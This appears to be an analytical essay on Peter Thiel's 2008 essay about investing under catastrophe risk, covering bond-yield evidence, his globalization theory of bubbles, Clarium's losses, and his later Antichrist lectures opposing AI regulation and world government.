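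Buffett had already admitted to a mistake of this kind. Berkshire, which had owned an insurer since 1967, lost more than $2 billion on the September 11 attacks. In his next letter to shareholders, he wrote that the industry had looked at its past experience instead of its exposure and taken on a huge terrorism risk without charging for it. He said he had broken the "Noah rule" that predicting rain doesn't count and building arks does.

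### Extinction risk and interest rates

Although the risk of extinction cancels out when investors compare two assets, it still affects whether they save at all. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that this risk should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who doubt that they will be alive in 20 years have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. An expected economic boom has the same effect, because people who expect to be rich also save less. Chow and colleagues add that extinction would make the return on both stocks and bonds minus 100 percent, just as it wipes out both the share and the cash in Thiel's example.

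Surveys from the end of the Cold War support a link between fear of war and lower saving. The economist Joel Slemrod compared twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984 in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*. Where 10 percent more of the population thought a world war likely, the net private saving rate was about 4 percentage points lower. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, by Russett and Slemrod, found the same pattern among Americans in 1990. These findings are correlations, and twenty countries is a small sample, but they suggest that ordinary savers did not simply act as though they would live forever.

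Bond yields allow a rough check on Thiel's odds. If his 1-in-10 chance of success applied over 20 years, a period he doesn't specify, and every failure left nobody to repay, a promise of $100 at the end would sell for about $10 today. That is a real return of about 12 percent a year. In early 2008, 20-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds yielded around 2 percent. Thiel may have picked 1 in 10 only for convenience, but he also suggests that extreme share valuations could be "an indirect measure of the narrowness of the path". Bond yields are a better measure, and they were too low to reflect such fear, which is consistent with his other claim that investors were complacent.

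More recent work on AI has not found a clear extinction signal either. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term Treasury yields fell around them, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The declines were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. If investors had become more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen. The price of ordinary Treasury bonds relative to inflation-protected ones also changed, and by the cancellation rule a change in the chance of extinction cannot explain that on its own. However, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download.

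Economists disagree about what the falling yields mean. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca that models AI raising growth from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate drops to near zero. This can happen if the gains go mostly to people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to fall behind. If Maresca is right, low yields are weak evidence of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

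*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, is the closest thing to a formal version of Thiel's story. It models investors who fear that AI will take their income and who buy AI shares as partial protection. With a 1 percent chance of such a shock in each period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. Thiel makes a similar suggestion about the internet boom, writing that investors in March 2000 perhaps saw with unusual clarity that the old economy was doomed and the new one was their only chance. But the shares in Chen's model help only investors who survive the shock, and a higher chance of extinction reduces the premium.

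### Bubbles as mistakes about globalization

Thiel makes a more ambitious claim about financial history, that almost every bubble has been a serious miscalculation of "the true probability of successful globalization". In 1720 the French bought shares in the Mississippi Company as if Louisiana were already rich, when it had a few thousand settlers. The British bought shares in the South Sea Company, which was supposed to open Spanish America to trade. In the 1920s Americans speculated on cars and radio, which seemed likely to bring the world together. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $11 in 1924 to $114 in September 1929 and fell below $3 by 1932. By 1989 Tokyo's stock market accounted for almost half the value of the world's shares because, Thiel says, people had begun to believe that Japan might run the planet.

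Thiel thinks the booms since the 1980s in Japan, the internet, housing, China and hedge funds are parts of a single "Great Boom", in which investors have applied the same story about a united world to one market after another. The Great Boom was never a bubble if globalization succeeds, but it was "the final and greatest bubble in history" if globalization fails.

Readers were divided. Casnocha couldn't follow the link between bubbles and globalization. Wilson called that link the most fascinating part of the essay, though he couldn't say whether he accepted the argument as a whole. Theopolis Institute's *Global Boom and Bust* (2018) finds the case compelling and a neat fit for the housing bubble. One of Wilson's commenters objected that cheap money almost always drives bubbles, and that the story about the future only helps to sell them.

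The details support the commenter. The South Sea Company's main business in 1720 was exchanging government debt for its own shares, and war with Spain had interrupted its American trade two years earlier. In the American housing crash, prices fell furthest in places like Las Vegas and Phoenix, which nobody considered centers of the world economy, and held up better in New York. Thiel also concedes in a note that technology produces equally large uncertainties, so many of his examples could just as well be mistakes about technology.

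Thiel admits that no evidence could falsify the thought experiment. In another note he adds that the world has only one history, so there is no direct way to measure the probability of successful globalization. This is a serious problem for the bubble theory, because if nobody can measure the true probability, nobody can show that the investors of 1720 or 1929 were wrong. They may have made a reasonable bet and lost.

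### The forecasts and Clarium's losses

Thiel's more specific forecasts are easier to check. He was right that the bubbles of 2008 would burst, and he singled out Miami condo brokers and lenders who had financed the housing boom. He was also right to distinguish China from "China", his term for the shares that Chinese insiders were willing to sell to outsiders. At the end of 2014 the Shanghai index stood at little more than half its 2007 peak, although the Chinese economy had more than doubled. He guessed that the great Chinese companies of 2014 might still be private in 2008. Alibaba's parent company was private then, and it went public in 2014 in the largest share offering up to that time.

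Other forecasts turned out worse. Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than Thiel feared, though his figures were a worry rather than a prediction. He wrote that China would become the leading economy in about 20 years if it kept growing at 10 percent a year, but its growth has since fallen by about half. He named inflation as the main danger of the Federal Reserve's policy, and American consumer prices fell in 2009. He listed Microsoft among the companies threatened by massive innovation, and Intel among the innovators. Microsoft became one of the most valuable companies in the world, while Intel lost its lead in chipmaking.

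Thiel's fund, Clarium, did worse than his forecasts. Parloff (2014), in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you*, reports that its central idea was that the world was running out of oil. The fund grew from about $10 million to more than $6 billion as oil rose from $40 a barrel in 2002 to nearly $140 in mid-2008. By February 2009 oil was back near $40. According to Gawker's *The Peter Thiel Bubble*, the main fund gained 58 percent in the first half of 2008, lost 39 percent in the second, and then missed the recovery. Spear's' *B'berg* (2011) puts the loss at about 23 percent for 2010, and at 65 percent in total for clients who had stayed since the 2008 peak.

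Thiel had foreseen the housing crash, but he told Parloff, "We didn't fully believe our own theories about how bad things were." Then he overreacted. By the logic of his essay, early 2009 was a time to buy, because investors should assume that the world will survive and own whatever would do well in that case. But he also warned in the essay that globalization would wane for a time, which gave him reasons to stay out of the market.

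Clarium's failure also undermines one of the essay's notes, in which Thiel argues that famous funds such as Long-Term Capital Management failed because they were not "macro" enough, rather than because of tactical blunders and poor risk controls, the usual explanation. *Thiel update* (2011), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes the financial journalist Felix Salmon's verdict that Thiel's calls were right but volatility and weak risk management undid Clarium.

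### The faith that "cannot be named"

Each part of the essay opens with a passage from the Bible, and these passages are an odd match for the investment advice. The first is about the days of Noah, when people ate, drank and married until the flood destroyed them. The section on globalization opens with the Tower of Babel, and the section on the Great Boom with a list of luxury goods from Revelation 18, in which merchants mourn the fall of Babylon. Thiel cuts the list off after "chariots", but in the King James Version it ends with "slaves, and souls of men". At the end of the section, he imagines markets for human organs and finally for something like "the stuff of the minds of men", which readers who knew the verse would recognize as its missing ending. He adds that one could be forgiven for thinking that the experiment had "gone terribly wrong".

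Thiel all but tells his readers to look for such things. In note 6 he says he refers only occasionally, "between the lines", to the question of which kind of globalization could save the world. He had described this kind of esoteric writing in the earlier essay. He hopes the right kind of globalization will bring "peace in our time", a phrase most readers associate with Neville Chamberlain's 1938 agreement with Hitler. He also warns against Milton's promise that the mind can make a heaven of hell, which Satan speaks in *Paradise Lost*.

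The most important of these passages concerns Hobbes. In Hobbes's theory, people escape the war of all against all by giving a monopoly on violence to a sovereign, the Leviathan. Fear of death replaces any higher purpose, and peaceableness replaces courage and wisdom as the greatest good. Thiel argues that a Leviathan in one country is not enough, because the war would continue between countries, so it must rule all nations. He gives this world ruler the devil's title, "prince of this world". Hobbes did not go that far. He agreed that sovereigns live in a state of war with one another, but thought it much less miserable than a war among individuals, because each sovereign protects its subjects' industry.

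If Thiel means the allusion seriously, the investor and the Christian want different things. Thiel says the best future lies on a narrow path between worldwide anarchy and worldwide tyranny. But the share in his example has only two outcomes, success and catastrophe, and he never asks what it would be worth under a world tyranny. It might be worth a great deal if the tyrant kept the markets open, so a high share price would not be evidence that the world had found the right path.

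In the last lines Thiel opposes the "reigning faith in efficient markets" and says that his own faith "seemingly still cannot be named". Christianity is the obvious candidate, although it is odd to call it unnameable after opening every section with a Bible quotation. He may also mean a faith that the course of history is not fixed, since he has just written that individual choices will decide the contest over globalization. The final epigraph, the vision in Revelation 21 of a new earth with "no more sea", favors the Christian reading. Thiel has described the sea as the home of Leviathan and the place where Britain built its empire of commerce.

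## What Thiel kept and what he reversed in his later warnings about AI and world government

In 2008 Thiel told investors they had no choice but to bet on globalization, but in 2023 he told a conference of Girard scholars in Paris that he feared a united world more than any technological catastrophe. Bullard reconstructs the lecture in *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* from people who heard it. Thiel said that the modern world had become far too scared of its own technology, and that the Antichrist would rise to power by playing on that fear. He has given versions of the lecture ever since.

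### The later argument

Thiel usually makes the argument through novels and Bible verses, but it comes down to four steps:

1. People who are frightened enough of a catastrophe will accept almost any control that promises to prevent it.
2. Control of a dangerous technology works only if it covers the whole world, because anyone left out can go on building it.
3. A power that could enforce such control everywhere would be a tyranny that nobody could leave.
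4. People who campaign on existential risk may therefore bring about something worse than what they fear.

The part about fear came from fiction. Thiel admires two stories about the Antichrist from before the First World War, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and one by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man takes over the world, and it is never clear why people let him. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, Thiel calls this a plot hole and offers the atomic bomb as the explanation. Since 1945, he says, the Antichrist could win "by talking about Armageddon all the time". He said much the same to Ross Douthat of the New York Times in June 2025: "You talk about existential risk nonstop" (quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*).

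Thiel relies on an opponent, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the claim that control must be global. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home. He concluded that a civilization with such a technology would probably need extremely effective policing and global governance to survive. Thiel says that for AI this would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He tends to leave out that Bostrom's conclusion was conditional on such a discovery, which Bostrom didn't claim anyone had made. Thiel told Douthat that world governance is people's "default political solution" to all these risks. Lonsdale, one of Thiel's Palantir co-founders, defends him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* and takes this remark as the key to the lectures.

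Thiel opposes a world state partly because of Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and partly because nobody could leave. People who dislike California's taxes can move to Texas, but he compares a world state to "East Germany with no escape". In February 2024 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler, that any list of existential risks should include "a one-world totalitarian government", which he found "at least as scary as the others". He also doesn't expect the tyranny to deliver the safety it promises. In the biblical order Armageddon follows the Antichrist, and Thiel imagines a communist world government under which the AI goes mad anyway.

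He also says that people should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon, because no one worries about the Antichrist. Neglect is a good reason to spend some time on a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely. Some people had in fact worried about a world tyranny. Bostrom listed a repressive global regime among the existential risks in 2002. In 2008, the year of Thiel's second essay, Bostrom co-edited a book on global catastrophes that included a chapter on totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan.

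The early nuclear age is the best available test of whether fear leads to world government. Thiel likes to cite *One World or None*, a 1946 film from the atomic scientists' campaign, which presented world government as the only alternative to destruction. People were about as frightened then as they have ever been, but neither world government nor destruction followed. Thiel's explanation is that anti-communism held back a communist world state from 1949 to 1989. But if rivalry between great powers is enough to prevent a world state, the rivalry between America and China should be preventing one now.

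### From Bostrom to Obama

In Paris, Thiel used Bostrom as his example. In September and October 2025, he gave four closed lectures in San Francisco. Someone leaked recordings, and the names he had mentioned became news. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that in the seventeenth or eighteenth century the Antichrist would have been a Dr. Strangelove doing evil science, but that today he is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Greta is the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg, and Eliezer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

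AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports that Thiel called Thunberg and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist", which would make them the Antichrist's followers. In the recordings, he complains that reporters say he denounced Thunberg as the Antichrist, and says she is at most a type or shadow of one. Arc also names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as a suspect, but Thiel was joking that Andreessen couldn't be the Antichrist because the Antichrist is popular.

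That autumn Thiel and Sam Wolfe published *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay in First Things on whether science will "summon or suppress the Antichrist". They trace the question from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), where they think Bacon hid a dream of abolishing God, through Jonathan Swift to the comics writers Alan Moore and Eiichiro Oda. Moore's *Watchmen* comes closest to Thiel's own argument, since its villain fakes an alien attack to frighten the superpowers into peace.

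In March 2026 Thiel took the lectures to Rome. The Catholic universities at first associated with the event later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. By the summer he was attacking Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical is about protecting human beings in the age of AI. Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, reports him saying that Leo was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation. In July he and Wolfe published a second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist". In it, Thiel faults Benedict XVI for being too timid to say openly that these are the end times, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*.

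He gave four more lectures in Nashville that September and October. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes recordings of the first two that Politico had obtained. Thiel said that Barack Obama and Pope Leo both knew AI was unpopular and wanted to "leverage that to boost their own popularity", and that Leo needed a distraction from the church's abuse scandals. He also said that effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety, "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". These claims are about motives. Obama had asked for a Democratic plan for AI policy, and even if he only wants votes, Thiel would still have to explain how an American law leads to a world state.

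In his Nashville talks, Thiel did not say who the Antichrist is. According to Motycka's *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, the series lasted about six hours. In *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*, an account of the last two evenings, VisuNews (2026) describes a speaker who seemed to be hedging.

### The institute Thiel paid for

Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky's work. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). ("The singularity" is the point at which machines smarter than people begin to improve themselves.) In February 2006 Thiel offered to match $100,000 in donations, and in 2007 he put up half of a $400,000 matching fund. He joined the institute's advisory board and eventually gave it more than $1.6 million. So he was backing one of the first people to campaign on AI risk when he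 published the first essay and wrote the second.

The institute also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit. Thiel took part in the first one, at Stanford in May 2006. At the next, in September 2007, he applied something like his investment argument to AI. According to press accounts, he told the audience that the booms of recent decades could be seen as bets on the singularity, or on stand-ins for it such as globalization. The essay he published a few months later uses the same reasoning but focuses mainly on globalization.

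In a talk at Stanford in November 2022, Thiel said that the institute's people had set out to build a friendly superhuman AI, but that around 2015 he noticed they no longer seemed to be working hard on it. He thought they had turned from transhumanists into Luddites. He was right that they had changed. Yudkowsky at first wanted to build such a machine as soon as possible, and by 2023 he was calling in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. But he changed because he had come to think that nobody knew how to make the machine safe, and calling him a Luddite doesn't answer that concern. The label also doesn't fit very well, since he said in the same article that he might exempt AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology.

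### What changed, and when

| | 2007 and 2008 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the world | A practical question, because of new weapons | Still a practical question, now with AI in front |
| The way through | Between anarchy and tyranny | Between Armageddon and the Antichrist |
| The Antichrist's promise | "Peace and security" | "Peace and safety" |
| The Antichrist and technology | Masters nature and supplies every comfort | Wants to stop science |
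| Who fears him | Mainly Schmitt | Thiel, in his own voice |
| The katechon | One mention in the body of the 2007 essay | A regular subject, with warnings attached |
| Uniting the world | Might prevent catastrophe, if done well | The greater danger |

Thiel's complaint about the public mood has also changed. In the essays, he thinks respectable people are too calm about the end of the world and wants them to think about it, but in the Paris lecture he thinks they are too frightened. The 2008 essay opens with Armageddon, so it looks suspicious by his later test. He seems to have noticed this problem, since Bullard quotes him as saying that people who talk too much about Armageddon may be "secretly pushing the agenda of the Antichrist".

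In the October 2024 interview, Thiel still wanted good globalization, and suggested sending negotiators who don't believe in free trade, because they would read the details. But he had based his 2008 advice on the belief that there is no alternative to globalization, and he now describes that belief as a kind of Stockholm syndrome that makes people too cheerful about every version of it. He also reuses his joke about North Korea's trade, which now leads him to ask whether globalization is just a corrupt racket.

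One explanation he has given for the change, in his conversation with Cowen, is that after September 11 he would have expected chaotic terrorism all over the world, but instead there was the Patriot Act and "incredible tracking of money flows". This fits the anxious tone of the first essay. But the Patriot Act became law in October 2001, almost three years before the Stanford workshop, and in his paper there he considered more secret surveillance, through Echelon, as a way to world peace. So the surveillance itself can't be the whole explanation, since his view of it also changed at some point.

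Thiel most likely reversed his position in the 2010s. In 2011 he published "The End of the Future", a National Review essay on slowing technological progress, and he still argues that a world without growth would turn nasty and authoritarian. In July 2019 he gave a keynote at the first American conference of the National Conservatives, who want a world of independent nations. By his 2022 Stanford talk he was attacking Bostrom's paper, and in Paris the next year he put the Antichrist at the center of his argument.

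### Control without a world state

A defender of AI safety can accept that a world state would be terrible and still deny that controlling AI requires one. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now, and the Nonproliferation Treaty and its inspectors deserve some of the credit. By 2023, international inspectors had also verified the destruction of every declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Neither effort involved a world government. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and then built an enormous secret program. Thiel could fairly say that only intrusive treaties work. In the 2024 Hoover interview he argued that if people treat nuclear weapons or climate change as absolute priorities, all power will have to be concentrated at the top.

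How intrusive an AI treaty would have to be depends on the hardware used for training. Companies train the most capable models in huge data centers, on specialized chips that only a few firms can make, so inspectors could count chips without monitoring keystrokes. If better methods let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers, Thiel's fear becomes much more reasonable. Yudkowsky's proposal is already among the harsher ones. He wants governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, which would require a great deal of force but not a world state.

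Most of the people Thiel attacks are asking for far less than world government. Pope Leo wants companies to build ethical guardrails into their models. Tuddenham notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has asked the AI industry to slow how quickly models gain new abilities, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Thiel is therefore now at odds with several people who build the technology. In February, Fortune (2026) raised a similar objection about Thunberg's cause, arguing that climate accords work through national legislatures.

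Thiel's argument about China is stronger than anything he says about the Antichrist. If America regulates AI alone, China may overtake it, but for the rules to bind China, someone has to enforce them there. He can present this as a choice between losing and tyranny, but America and the Soviet Union found a third option when they agreed to limit their missiles and let each other verify compliance. Such an agreement depends on two powers that distrust each other, so it could not exist under a world state.

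### The theologians' objections

Palaver, whom Thiel met in 1996 according to Bullard (Falter gives an earlier date), agrees with Schmitt that a unified world could become totalitarian, but rejects his remedy. Schmitt looked for a katechon and settled on Hitler. In a 1996 paper, Palaver argued that Schmitt had served the Antichrist without knowing it, because horror at the Nazis' crimes helped produce the United Nations, the kind of global institution Schmitt had wanted to prevent. This argument is the background to Palaver's 2025 essay, whose title calls on Christians to desacralize the katechon, since people who believe their government is holding back the end of the world will excuse almost anything it does.

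Thiel has accepted much of this. In early 2025 he was handing out T-shirts that read "Don't Immanentize the Katechon", meaning that no one should identify the katechon with anything on earth. He told Cowen that he "wouldn't put too much weight on it", and that a katechon always risks becoming the Antichrist. His example was anti-communism, which he thinks turned into the first President Bush's new world order once it had won. But unlike Palaver, he doesn't embrace nonviolence. In the 2024 Hoover interview he called Mother Teresa a greater saint than Constantine, the first Christian emperor of Rome, but admitted that he preferred "the Christianity of Constantine".

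Other theologians have been less patient with Thiel. Yuin Labs' *Termites* quotes the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, who says that for Thiel any attempt to regulate AI becomes "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist". Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, rejects the claim that no one else talks about the Antichrist. Baker, in *The Church of Silicon*, quotes Yudkowsky, who also objects on religious grounds, as saying that authorities in several denominations find Thiel's view of AI regulation incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

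Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, accused Thiel of "heresy against the liberal consensus", which is a political complaint in religious language. *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic*, a First Things essay sympathetic to Thiel, replies that Benanti is showing his own anxieties. It argues that the demand for a world state that promises safety comes from envy. But people who make that demand out of envy can still be right that a technology is dangerous.

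### Palantir

A tyranny that watched everyone would need software like Palantir's. USC Dornsife says the company's work contradicts Thiel's lectures, and Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, argues that Thiel's wealth, influence and surveillance technology make him a top candidate for the Antichrist. When Douthat asked whether he might be building the Antichrist's tools, Thiel replied, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." Palaver told Bullard that Thiel seemed to go along with both sides, and that this was a good strategy for someone who can afford it. Palaver had noticed in Thiel "traces of deep fear", of death and of terrorism.

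A better defence than the one Thiel gave is that Palantir works for national governments, and strong nations are the main obstacle to a world state. But Thiel has also said that the United States is a natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. If it can change from one into the other, it will still have Palantir's software afterwards, and Thiel hasn't said what would prevent that.

A July article in Fortune (2026) raises the simpler suspicion that Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who would regulate his businesses. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, though an investor with a stake in AI could still be right about world government.

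### Did the essays foretell the lectures?

Bullard sees one line of thought running from Palaver's 1996 paper to Thiel's lectures, and the later warnings clearly grew out of the two early essays. In "The Straussian Moment," Thiel already had the Antichrist's slogan and Schmitt's question about who would hold power in a united world. In "The Optimistic Thought Experiment," he gave Hobbes's world sovereign the devil's title.

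Thiel's early essays could have led to something other than his later warnings. In 2004 he suggested a worldwide surveillance network, which Bullard finds strange for someone so suspicious of global unity, but it is strange only if that suspicion already outweighed his fear of terrorism. Readers who know the lectures notice the "prince of this world" and pass over New Defense, an industry meant to protect people from dangerous technologies. By 2008 Thiel was already paying for research on how to keep AI from killing everyone, and someone who read both essays that year might reasonably have expected him to continue for the next decade.
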